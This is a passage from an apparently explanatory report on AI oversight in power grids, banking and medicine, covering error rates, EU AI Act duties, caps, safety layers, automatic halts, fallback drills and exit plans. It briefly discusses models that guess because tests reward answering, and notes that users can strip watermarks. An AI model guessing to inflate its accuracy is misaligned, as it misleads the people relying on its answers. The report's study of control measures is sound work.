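Claude Opus 5.5 gets the most questions right, but about one in five of its definite answers is wrong. Gemini 4 Argon is wrong far less often but leaves about half the questions without a full answer. A trading desk that can look facts up elsewhere might prefer Argon, and someone who wants ideas to check might prefer Opus, but neither could make that choice from a warning that AI can make mistakes.

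A model that knows more does not necessarily guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra answered a larger share of questions correctly than any model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, yet its guessing rate was 59 per cent. Developers have had little reason to discourage guessing because, as Artificial Analysis (2025) argued when it launched the test, grading without a penalty for wrong answers rewards models for attempting every question. A supplier could truthfully advertise high accuracy without disclosing how often its model guesses.

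Such figures also go out of date quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's successor scored 59 per cent two months later, although Artificial Analysis had revised the questions in between. If a supplier replaces the model behind a control-room assistant, the utility's recorded error rates are for a model it no longer uses. The test also measures only recall of facts, so a utility still needs error rates for its own task under local weather conditions.

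### What the EU's AI Act requires

Three articles of the AI Act require different kinds of transparency for different audiences.

Article 13 requires developers of high-risk AI to make a system's operation transparent enough for "deployers", the organisations that use the system, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that cover the system's measured accuracy and the circumstances known to affect it. The instructions must include information about the training data "when appropriate" and about ways of explaining the output "where applicable". *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide to the article, therefore recommends explanation techniques as a way to comply. A utility could cite Article 13 when asking a supplier for error rates by temperature, but the quoted qualifiers give the supplier some room to provide less.

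The article does not apply yet. Its starting dates, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, are the same as those for the human-oversight rules in Article 14, which for critical infrastructure means 2 December 2027. It will also cover only high-risk systems. For electricity supply, that category covers AI that serves as a safety component, so a demand forecast that a utility uses only to buy power may fall outside it. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include trading algorithms.

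Article 50, on generated content, has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, developers must ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must add machine-readable marks to its output. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest if nobody has reviewed it. The Commission's concerns include misinformation, fraud and impersonation. Control rooms benefit only incidentally. A chatbot's fault report should carry a mark that software can detect, but the duty to disclose AI-written text applies to material published to inform the public, not to a utility's internal notes.

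Article 53 covers general-purpose models, such as the LLMs behind chatbots. Their developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, partly so that copyright holders can enforce their rights. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by then, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers must also give technical documentation to companies that build a model into their own products, which could include a utility's software supplier. The public summary describes broad sources, such as large datasets and heavily used websites, so an engineer could not use it to tell whether a model would interpret a particular substation's protection settings correctly.

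Article 13 is the only one of the three aimed at the organisations that run critical systems, and the only one not yet in effect.

### Where the argument could fail

The argument for transparency depends on the premise that false beliefs cause overreliance. But people also use systems they distrust when they are short of time or staff, and more information would not change that. How many of the people who follow wrong advice believe the AI is reliable?

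It is also unclear how much anyone can predict about a model from an account of its training. Anyone who looks can see what is missing from five winters of weather data, but a list of sources for an LLM trained on a large part of the internet will not reveal which engineering facts it gets wrong. Bias also has sources other than the data. Solaiman and colleagues point out that choices made during training, techniques for compressing a model and even the choice of hardware can amplify it. A fair test would be to give engineers the training summary, ask them to predict where the model will fail, and check their predictions.

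Labels on AI-generated content may not survive copying, editing and forwarding. Solaiman and colleagues note that users can get around watermarks, the hidden signals that identify AI-generated material. Detection software becomes less accurate as AI improves, and it often mistakes non-native speakers' writing for a machine's. If only some AI-written reports in a control room are labeled, staff may assume that a person wrote the others and trust those more than before. A report's origin is also not a good guide to its accuracy, since a tired engineer can write down the wrong figure too.

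The hardest question is whether people who receive all this information adjust their reliance in the right direction. Zarifis and Cheng expect transparency to strengthen trust, which they consider a benefit partly because customers who trust an AI adviser are less likely to use several systems in parallel or second-guess its advice. In a critical system, both habits are safeguards, and Danielsson and Uthemann advise financial authorities to consult several AI vendors. A supplier that is open about a weak model might therefore win more trust than the model deserves. People might also discount anything labelled as AI, including good forecasts. In the winter example, success would mean relying on the model less at −12°C and as much as before on mild nights. Experiments on labels, disclosure and explanations, which a later section covers, can answer the question only if they measure these two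 cases separately.

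## The case for relying on AI that has passed its tests

Human approval and disclosure both depend on people, who have to notice the AI's errors or act on what they are told. A third approach depends less on the operator and more on testing. Its supporters would measure an AI's errors on its intended task, compare them with the errors people make, and use the AI if it does clearly better. They see little point in having someone second-guess every output once it has passed.

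Supporters of relying on tested AI argue that critics hold it to a standard that nobody applies to people. They say a single bad forecast is weak evidence against an AI, because a utility also needs to know how often its own forecasters would have been wrong over the same year.

### Human error as the yardstick

Psychologists compared people's predictions with those of statistical formulas long before modern AI. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed 20 of these comparisons, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better. In 2000 Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas beat people by 10 per cent on average, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) recount in *Algorithm Aversion*.

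Driverless taxis offer a newer comparison, in which no person approves each manoeuvre. Waymo, a sister company of Google, reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had over the same 271 million miles. Its figures imply about three such crashes, against about 58 for human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of American car insurers, made its own comparison over about 50 million miles and found 1.28 Waymo crashes of all kinds per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

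How safe an AI looks depends on what it is compared with. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who object that Waymo's cars carry expensive sensors, while the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. The gap in accident rates may then mostly reflect automatic emergency braking, which a human driver could have too. A utility should likewise compare an AI with forecasters who have good conventional software.

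Some decisions leave no time for a person to intervene. If a remote supervisor took two seconds to approve an emergency stop, a car going 30 miles per hour would travel about 27 metres further before it started braking. A bank has to accept or refuse a card payment while the customer waits at the till. In such cases the alternative to AI is an automatic system with fixed rules, whose behaviour engineers can often work out in advance. The need for speed is therefore an argument for automation, but only sometimes for AI. It doesn't apply to slower decisions, such as how much reserve to buy for tomorrow.

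Where an AI is better than a human, refusing to use it also harms people, although the victims are hard to identify. Newspapers don't report an ordinary car crash, for example, as a failure to use a driverless taxi.

### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. They suspected that this happens because people forgive a person's mistake more readily than the same mistake by a machine.

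In their first study, 361 people acted as a business school's admissions officer and predicted how real students had ranked in their class, using details such as test scores and work experience. Some first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, some saw a statistical model's results, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

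People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. On average the model missed by about 23 percentiles in practice and people missed by about 27, so the model's errors were easy to see and its advantage was modest. But the same happened in a second task, ranking American states by airline passengers, where people's errors were 90 to 97 per cent larger than the model's. Across all five studies, 83 per cent of those who saw both sets of results had seen the model do better. Seeing the model's errors lowered their confidence in it, but their confidence in people mostly did not fall after they saw people's larger errors.

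Supporters of tested AI conclude that leaving the final decision to a human may make the service worse, because an operator who has seen a good AI fail once may start overruling it. The experiments do not quite establish this, because participants had little at stake and chose a single forecaster for all rounds, whereas an operator judges recommendations one at a time.

Later research also makes aversion look weaker and less general. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion of about a fifth of a standard deviation, falling close to zero in the most recent years. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes a review of more than 160 studies in which people preferred AI if they thought it more capable than a person and the task did not call for personal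 treatment. On that basis, people would probably welcome AI for forecasting electricity demand but resist it for diagnosing their own illness. Some caution persists in medicine, where participants in two experiments in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* generally took longer to evaluate advice from an AI than from a human.

Aversion to AI and overreliance on it can occur in the same control room. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had not seen a forecasting model's results were more confident in the model than in human forecasts. Operators of an AI that rarely errs have few chances to lose that confidence.

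### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening has produced some of the best evidence for testing AI and then using it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each scan. In AI-supported screening, an AI sent each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

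Screening with AI support caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent with two radiologists and no AI. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer, so false alarms were no more common with AI. The AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*.

The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show only that the rate with AI would be no more than 20 per cent higher, and they did. The published rates imply that AI-supported screening found about 76 more cancers but was followed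 by only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers found may have been dangerous tumours caught early and others growths that would never have caused harm, but these results don't show how many were of each kind.

At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial supports using tested AI to assist radiologists, not relying on it completely. Kristina Lång, whose team ran the trial, says in Lundagård's *New study: AI more effective in breast cancer detection* that the gain in cancers found grew from 20 to 29 per cent because radiologists learned to work with the AI, which stayed the same. She expects there would be many more false alarms without the radiologists.

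Another Swedish study comes closer to testing AI without a person. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported that in 2023 Karin Dembrower and colleagues at the Karolinska Institute found that AI alone performed on par with two radiologists. Lång's trial had no group that relied on AI alone, so it cannot settle the disagreement. It also could not show how well radiologists would read scans unaided after ten years of working with AI. Half the women in the trial had their scans read without AI, so Swedish hospitals still had a working alternative at the time.

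### The UK's adoption plan for finance

Governments also treat slow adoption as an economic cost. In June 2026 Rachel Reeves, then the British chancellor, said at the AI Adoption Summit that she wanted the UK to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. She cited an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to the country's productivity growth over the next decade.

On 14 July, Harriet Rees and Rohit Dhawan, technology executives at Starling Bank and Lloyds Banking Group, set out how banks and insurers could adopt AI faster in the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026). They call the wider use of AI a "strategic imperative" for growth, competitiveness and financial resilience. The government welcomed the independent report and accepted the recommendations addressed to it. The policy stayed in place when the government changed soon afterwards. In November the Treasury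 reappointed Rees and Dhawan to coordinate the work into 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Treasury extends financial services AI initiative* (2026).

The plan includes testing through a proposed assurance scheme. Each firm now checks each AI model itself. Under the scheme, a qualified assessor would evaluate a supplier's AI against agreed standards, for example on reliability and cybersecurity, and regulators could accept the certificate as evidence of basic checks. techUK, a trade body for technology companies, thinks this could dramatically reduce duplicated work. Each firm would rightly remain responsible for the risks of its own use, because a general certificate cannot establish how well a model spots fraud among one bank's customers. A flaw that the assessor missed could also reach every bank that accepted the certificate. A later section discusses such joint failures.

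Rees and Dhawan do not propose complete reliance. They also want firms to share reports of AI incidents and near misses, and regulators to assess the most important AI and cloud suppliers. They give the supplier assessments high priority, but only medium priority to the assurance scheme and the incident reports, which are both voluntary. That ranking is odd if tests justify faster adoption. Both men work for banks that stand to gain from faster adoption. When the Treasury first appointed them in January, a parliamentary committee had just warned that regulators' approach to AI exposed the public and the financial system to "potential serious harm", as Computer Weekly's *UK government appoints banking tech bosses as AI champions* reports.

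Most firms have so far kept people involved. In a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 80 per cent of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out (Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services*, 2026). The Financial Conduct Authority tells firms to stress-test their AI and plan for its failure.

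### When reliance pays

A small calculation shows what an AI's better average is worth. Suppose a payment company makes 1,000 decisions a day about suspicious transactions. People get 30 of them wrong and the AI gets 10 wrong. If each error costs 1 unit, the AI saves 20 units a day. On one day in 1,000, however, it also fails across the whole system, perhaps after a faulty update. (The figures are invented.)

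Over 1,000 days the AI saves 20,000 units on ordinary errors and suffers one such failure, on average. Relying on it pays only while that failure costs less than 20,000 units. In general:

break-even cost of a failure = saving per day ÷ chance of a failure on any one day

The threshold of 20,000 units is generous. If the failure made all 1,000 decisions wrong but each error did the usual amount of harm, the total would be about 1,000 units and the AI would still be well worth having. To reach 20,000 units, the average error that day would have to do 20 times as much harm as usual. That is unlikely if each error delays one customer's payment, but quite possible if the errors together stop shops from taking money or, in a power grid, cause a blackout. The case for tested AI is therefore weakest where errors combine to do more harm than they would separately.

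The threshold also falls quickly if the test results were too favourable.

| What turns out to be true | Saving per day | Chance of system-wide failure | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test results were right | 20 units | 1 day in 1,000 | 20,000 units |
| The AI makes 20 errors a day, not 10 | 10 units | 1 day in 1,000 | 10,000 units |
| System-wide failures are more common | 20 units | 1 day in 200 | 4,000 units |
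| Both | 10 units | 1 day in 200 | 2,000 units |

An AI may make more errors than expected if its tests did not resemble real use. Waymo's record comes from pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026), and it varies even among cities. The IIHS found that Waymo's cars crashed 4 per cent more often than human drivers in Austin (Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handle construction sites. Federal data showed no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix (Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*), so the company seems to have acted before the problem caused a crash there. Waymo's cars were not ready for every road despite their good average record, and the company had to keep looking for problems after the launch.

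An AI's performance can also change after the tests. Fraudsters learn what it overlooks, and a supplier may replace the model. Catching such changes requires continuous measurement. Infobae reports that IIHS president David Harkey warned that current data collection on driverless cars is not good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion.

The rarer a failure is, the harder it is to measure how often it happens. If a system-wide failure happens on one day in 1,000, a year-long trial has about a 69 per cent chance of seeing none, and its organisers could easily record the risk as zero. Even after 271 million miles, Waymo has too little data to report fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic.

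### Dependence on reliable technology

In reply to the worry about losing skills, supporters also argue that if an AI is reliable enough, a utility has no more reason to preserve its old way of forecasting than a bank has to preserve paper ledgers. People already depend on machines they could not replace by hand, and few regard this as a failure. Hospitals cannot work without electricity, and banks do not train clerks to balance accounts on paper in case the computers stop.

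The comparison holds for some AI. It can hold for a demand forecast if the model has stayed the same for years, because each day's consumption shows how far off the previous day's forecast was, and engineers build up a long record of when the model fails. The comparison is weaker for an AI whose errors look just like its correct answers. A wrongly approved payment may go unnoticed for months, whereas everyone in a hospital notices a power cut. It also matters whether there are alternatives. Rees and Dhawan write that UK banks have "no viable option" at present but to rely on a small number of global AI and cloud providers.

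Hospitals also keep generators and test them, so even their dependence on electricity is not complete. The payment company could similarly maintain a manual service and rehearse using it. Suppose a system-wide failure would cost 50,000 units, an average of 50 a day, while the AI saves only 20 a day. If the manual service cost 5 units a day and cut the loss from a failure to 5,000, an average of 5 a day, the company would come out 10 units a day ahead by using the AI.

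## The case for limits and fallbacks that do not depend on a watchful human

The payment company's rehearsed manual service would help it through an AI failure even if nobody had been watching the AI when it went wrong. Supporters of a fourth approach expect operators to be bored, hurried or out of practice on some days, so they want every critical system to have safeguards that still work on those days. Some of these safeguards limit what an AI can do to the equipment, while others keep the organisation able to work without the AI.

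### The weakness of human approval

One argument against relying on human approval is that it can lead institutions to adopt unreliable tools. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use to help make decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Green concludes from earlier research that people are unable to oversee algorithms in the way these policies expect, a claim that a later section examines. He argues that the policies also do harm. A court that would otherwise reject an unreliable risk score may adopt it because a judge will have the final say. The policy makes the tool look legitimate without making it safer, and the agency and its supplier can blame the judge when something goes wrong.

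Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision and to produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan. Under such a rule, a utility could not just promise that an operator would approve every instruction. It might have to include faulty instructions in a trial and count how many the operators stopped.

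In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish looks at who takes the blame when oversight fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of technology that the operator barely controlled. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators took much of the blame, though a valve had stuck open and a light on the control panel showed only that the system had signalled it to close.

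A few well-known accidents cannot show how often this happens, but they weaken the argument that a person should approve each action so that somebody can answer for it. For example, an operator who approves 300 instructions in an eight-hour shift would need ten hours to check them all properly at two minutes each. The operator would be answerable for every instruction without having had time to check them all.

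Some banks and insurers have developed similar doubts from practical experience. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables with firms it regulates. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that participants saw AI agents as a challenge to the idea of a human in the loop. They also doubted the traditional safeguard of validating a model by working out how its inputs lead to its outputs. Several wanted more testing, monitoring and guardrails around the results of whole AI systems. The difficulty they describe is real, although these firms also have an interest in the matter because they would save money if they had fewer actions to approve. Approving every step of an agent's work slows it to human speed, and a person who avoids this by approving steps in bulk cannot examine each one.

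### Caps, safety layers and automatic halts

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) call the alternative "bounded autonomy". They would let AI act alone on tasks for which people are physically too slow, such as balancing electrical loads within milliseconds, provided the system is safe by design. A person would have to approve high-consequence actions, such as restoring service after a failure. In a crisis, people would be "in command", setting the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds at which control returns to them. One utility might use several of these arrangements at once and switch between them.

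The paper is an argument about how to design systems, mainly robots, and does not measure how well bounded autonomy works. Sharma and Pursiainen accept that stress and too much information impair human judgement in a crisis, when events may also be unlike anything in the AI's training data. The limits therefore have to be in place before a crisis begins.

The simplest limit is a cap on the size and speed of the AI's actions. Its main benefit is time. Suppose a small grid has 150 megawatts of automatic reserve, spare output that other power stations supply within seconds without an instruction. If the AI wrongly cuts a plant's output, the reserve covers the shortfall until it runs out:

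time to correct the error = reserve ÷ fastest change the AI can make

In a hypothetical example, an AI controls a gas plant that can cut its output by 50 megawatts a minute, which would exhaust a 150-megawatt reserve in three minutes. If engineers cap the AI at 20 megawatts a minute, people and other safeguards have seven and a half minutes to respond. A cap of 5 megawatts a minute would give them half an hour, but the AI could not keep up if morning demand rose by 10 megawatts a minute. Engineers also need to cap the total change across all plants, or the AI could exhaust the reserve by cutting output at ten plants at once, each within its own limit.

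In August 2012, faulty software, not AI, at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found the following year that Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails referring to the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. An effective cap on the firm's total exposure, which Knight lacked, could have stopped the orders without anyone reading an email.

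Unlike a cap, which restricts every action in the same way, an independent safety layer takes account of the state of the system. It is a second, simpler controller between the AI and the equipment that checks each instruction against fixed rules and blocks any that break them. To be independent, it needs its own sensors and rules that the AI has no permission to change. Engineers should also be able to predict what it will do. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a technical report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC on such non-AI safety functions for equipment that AI controls. They also note that the EU's AI Act calls, where relevant, for built-in constraints that a high-risk system cannot override.

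Banks have a version of such limits for LLMs. The June edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), which record discussions among banks, technology firms and academics, describes "execution boundaries" between a model's unpredictable reasoning and the predictable software that carries out actions. For example, an LLM might draft a payment, but ordinary software would check the payee and amount before sending any money. Members said the techniques for building such guardrails were increasingly well established.

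An automatic halt, or circuit breaker, stops the AI altogether when a measurement crosses a set limit. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February report that members studying novel, high-impact uses of AI thought predefined circuit breakers might suit some of the riskier uses. Others worried that a kill switch could itself disrupt a critical function, for instance by blocking payments across the financial system. They also noted that AI agents may act too quickly for existing ways of stopping them.

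Whoever designs a halt must therefore decide what happens next. Security Buzz's *AI Is Moving Into Operational Technology* lists three possible safe states for an industrial process: manual control, a frozen setting, and a mode in which the AI only observes. A frozen setting is safe for a power station while demand is steady, but soon becomes dangerous if demand is rising. A payment network has no equivalent safe state, because customers are waiting at the till. People may also react to the halt itself. China's stock exchanges introduced automatic trading halts on 4 January 2016 and dropped them that week, after traders seemed to rush to sell before a halt could stop them.

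### One faulty command in a grid control room

The following invented example shows how the safeguards work together. On a cold evening, a broken data feed reports mild weather. The AI that runs the grid's power stations predicts that people will turn down their heating and orders a gas plant to cut its output from 400 megawatts to 100. Demand has not changed, and the only operator on duty is on the phone about something else.

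| Minute | What the AI does | What the safeguards and staff do | Plant's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Orders a cut of 300 megawatts | The cap slows the cut to 20 megawatts a minute | 400 megawatts |
| 3 | Continues the cut | The safety layer detects that the grid's frequency is too low and refuses further cuts | 340 megawatts |
| 4 | Repeats the order three times | The automatic halt removes the AI's access to the plant and sounds an alarm | 340 megawatts |
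| 6 | Can no longer send instructions | The operator starts raising output by 10 megawatts a minute, as practised in drills | 340 megawatts, rising |
| 12 | Still has no access | The operator keeps control of the plant | 400 megawatts |

The shortfall peaks at 60 megawatts, well within the 150-megawatt reserve, so nobody loses power. Without the safeguards, the plant would have completed the whole cut in six minutes and left the grid 150 megawatts short even after using all its reserve. Protective equipment would then have disconnected some customers. Requiring an operator to approve each instruction might not have helped, because the operator's screen would have shown the same mild weather, whereas the safety layer measured the frequency directly.

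These safeguards would miss some errors. If the AI had cut only 30 megawatts too much, the frequency might have stayed above the safety layer's limit, and the grid would have kept running with less reserve for the next fault without anyone knowing. A layer that can only refuse instructions also cannot help if demand climbs and the AI fails to raise output. Engineers would need another rule that starts a reserve plant when frequency falls, whatever the AI does. The frequency meter could fail too, so the safety layer and the automatic halt should use separate meters.

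### Practising without the AI

By minute six, the outcome again depends on a person, who has to know how to run the plant by hand. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system* argues that plants and hospitals should test their human fallback deliberately. Many hospitals use AI to sort alarms and flag abnormal test results. If those tools fail after clinicians have let their manual skills lapse, care will slow when delays would harm patients most.

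A utility could begin with drills on a simulator and then switch the AI off in the real control room on a quiet night. Later drills could come without warning. In each drill, managers would record how long the crew took to regain control and what it got wrong. A crew that needs 12 minutes is too slow for a grid whose reserve lasts 7.5 minutes. The utility would then have to train the crew, lower the AI's cap or hold more reserve.

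A drill should also remove whatever else would fail along with the AI. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that critical infrastructure depends on AI while AI depends on the same infrastructure for electricity, water and communications. A utility whose AI runs in a distant data centre could lose it during a blackout, when staff want its help to restore power. The utility's drill should therefore include a night without the AI, the internet connection and perhaps the phones.

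### Changing suppliers

People can cover for an AI for a few hours, but a longer interruption may require a replacement. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, included this problem in a set of 20 short case studies of AI use that it published on 19 October 2026. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that some firms had built products around a single model with no viable alternative or exit plan. One had to redesign its product when the supplier retired the model. Another firm had designed its service to avoid depending on one provider.

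The FCA also found firms that accepted suppliers' assurances without testing them. This may be common. Legal 500 reports that in a survey the FCA and the Bank of England published the same month, 81 per cent of respondents relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for their most important third-party systems. A bank may receive compensation under a contract after an outage, but it still needs another way to process payments while the system is down.

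To test an exit plan, staff could send a sample of each day's work to both the current supplier's model and a second supplier's, compare the results, and occasionally switch the live service to the second for a day. They would then know how much accuracy they would lose by switching and how long the change takes. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables expected switching to become harder as firms build models into agents throughout their core business. A second supplier may also offer little protection if it uses the same underlying model or cloud service as the first, as the later section on shared dependence discusses.

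### Learning from near misses

The control-room error caused no blackout, so under many reporting rules it would not count as an incident, but near-miss reporting would capture it. If the utility told its regulator, other utilities could check whether they used the same weather feed. System-wide failures are too rare for one company to learn much from its own, but near misses are more common and do less damage.

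The FCA plans to extend its existing rules on major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. Legal 500 reports that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, called near-miss reporting for AI agents a regulatory priority. At the June meeting of the Bank of England's consortium, members suggested standardising reports so that firms could learn from each other's failures. A group within the consortium proposed four steps that firms could follow when an AI's output departs from expectations:

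1. identify the type of failure;
2. detect how it shows up in signals that staff can observe;
3. establish the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it;
4. use controls chosen in advance to contain it.

Automatic safeguards make near misses easier to report, because a safety layer can log every command it blocks, even when nobody is watching. Companies will still have reasons to withhold those logs, since reporting a near miss may invite an inspection. They will soon report less if regulators punish them for honest reports.

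### Widening authority in stages

After the faulty command, the utility has to decide how much control to give back to the AI. Under a staged approach, the AI would first advise, then act only with approval, and then act alone under a tight cap that engineers gradually relax. It would move up a stage after a good record and down after a serious error.

A good record has to be longer than it might seem. When a system makes no serious errors in a series of independent trials, statisticians use a rule of thumb for the highest error rate that is still plausible, with 95 per cent confidence:

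highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials

After 1,000 instructions without a serious error, the true rate of such errors could still be about 3 in 1,000. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the utility would need about 30,000 error-free instructions. At 300 per shift and three shifts a day, that takes just over a month.

The AI's performance in a mild month is weak evidence of how it will perform on a night at −12°C. The utility could therefore let the AI act alone in ordinary weather and require human approval for its decisions whenever the temperature goes outside the range in which it has proved reliable. The Paypers (2026) reports that the FCA similarly wants assurance of AI agents to be "continuous" and "conditional".

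Expanding an AI's role in stages does not fully answer Danielsson and Uthemann's worry that success at easy tasks will lead people to give it harder ones. A utility could follow the procedure and still promote its AI on irrelevant evidence, such as a good record of scheduling maintenance when the new task is restoring power after a storm. The evidence has to come from the new task or a realistic simulation of it. Each promotion should also depend on the crew passing a drill, because a more capable AI leaves them with less practice.

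### The Anthropic models withdrawn in June 2026

At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including foreign employees of Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The government gave it 90 minutes to do so, according to the law-firm analysis in Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026).

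The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Some trusted American organisations were due to get Mythos 5 back on 28 June. Most customers therefore went without the models for about 19 days.

There is little public evidence of how customers coped, and the disruption was probably smaller than the dates suggest. Anthropic had released both models only that week, and Mythos 5 only to selected partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Few organisations could have built a critical service around either model in a few days. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available (Fortune, 2026), so many customers could presumably return to what they had used the week before.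 The withdrawal therefore does not show what would happen if a hospital lost an AI it had relied on for years.

The order shows how quickly access can end, and for a reason that no accuracy test would reveal. An exit plan that assumes 30 days' notice from the supplier would have been useless that evening. Keeping an older model from the same company was enough this time only because the order named just two models. An order against the whole company would have removed the older models too. A second American supplier might not have helped a foreign bank if the government had restricted both. Mondaq warns companies outside the United States that they may lose access to the most advanced American tools. A utility that needs protection from this risk could keep a simpler model on its own computers.

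### Cost, competition and fading skills

Every one of these safeguards costs money, because caps slow a useful AI, a second supplier charges fees, and drills take staff away from other work. Pendleton and colleagues argue that it is cheaper to act now, before organisations have built AI so deeply into critical infrastructure that changing course becomes prohibitively expensive. They compare AI with the internet. Utilities began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They also think current investment in AI is large enough to cover the cost of making it resilient. Their argument is a good reason to design safety layers and exit plans at the start, but how much a particular utility should spend depends on what a failure would cost there.

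Competition is a harder problem. Suppose a rival of the payment company buys the same AI, which saves 20 units a day, but doesn't pay the 5 units a day for a manual service. The rival will make 5 units more on every ordinary day. If a system-wide failure happens on one day in 1,000, the rival has about a one-in-three chance of going three years without one, and until a failure comes it will look like the better-run business. When a failure does come, shops and customers may bear much of the cost.

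Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, argues that competition in AI is a marathon as well as a sprint, and that success in the marathon depends on the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Firms and countries that prepare for repeated accidents could therefore overtake those that led early. Jackson relies on scenarios, which show that this could happen, not that it usually will. The argument is more persuasive for countries than for firms, because a country suffers most of the damage from its own blackouts, whereas a firm can leave others to bear part of the damage it causes. Where firms can do this, they will adopt too few fallbacks voluntarily, and a regulator would have to require them of every competitor.

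Regulators have so far mostly stopped short of this. The FCA's case studies create no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), although existing rules on resilience apply to AI. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that separate reviews of five sectors all found AI adoption moving faster than governance, even at the most capable organisations. A regulator that wanted to compare fallbacks would also need a way to measure them. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* says that no method of tracking AI's effect on infrastructure resilience is yet in wide use. RAND Europe is developing one with the UK's AI Security Institute. The method would record how exposed an organisation is to AI,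 what makes it fragile and how well developed its safeguards are.

Critics can also object that a fallback crew will perform poorly because it rarely does the job. This is Bainbridge's irony again, and two drills a year may not overcome it. One reply is that the fallback does not have to match the normal service. A crew without AI could run the grid on a simpler schedule with more reserve, which burns more fuel but takes less skill. A hospital could treat urgent cases and postpone the rest.

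Another reply is that crews could practise more. If each of five crews runs the control room by hand for one shift a month, together they cover 60 of the year's 1,095 shifts. The utility loses about 5.5 per cent of the AI's savings and bears the cost of any extra mistakes. Nobody can say in advance whether one shift a month is enough, because skills fade at different rates in different jobs. The utility would have to time its crews and add shifts if they get slower.

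The most awkward objection is that people also have to maintain the limits. If a cap blocks a sensible instruction, an operator may raise it temporarily and forget to lower it. After a few years of such exceptions, the cap may restrict nothing. Operators may also watch the AI less closely because they know there is a safety layer. Engineers can reduce the first problem by making every exception expire automatically and requiring a second person to approve any permanent change. For the second, they can disconnect the equipment each month, send the safety layer a faulty instruction, and check that the layer blocks it.

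## Whether people catch the AI's mistakes

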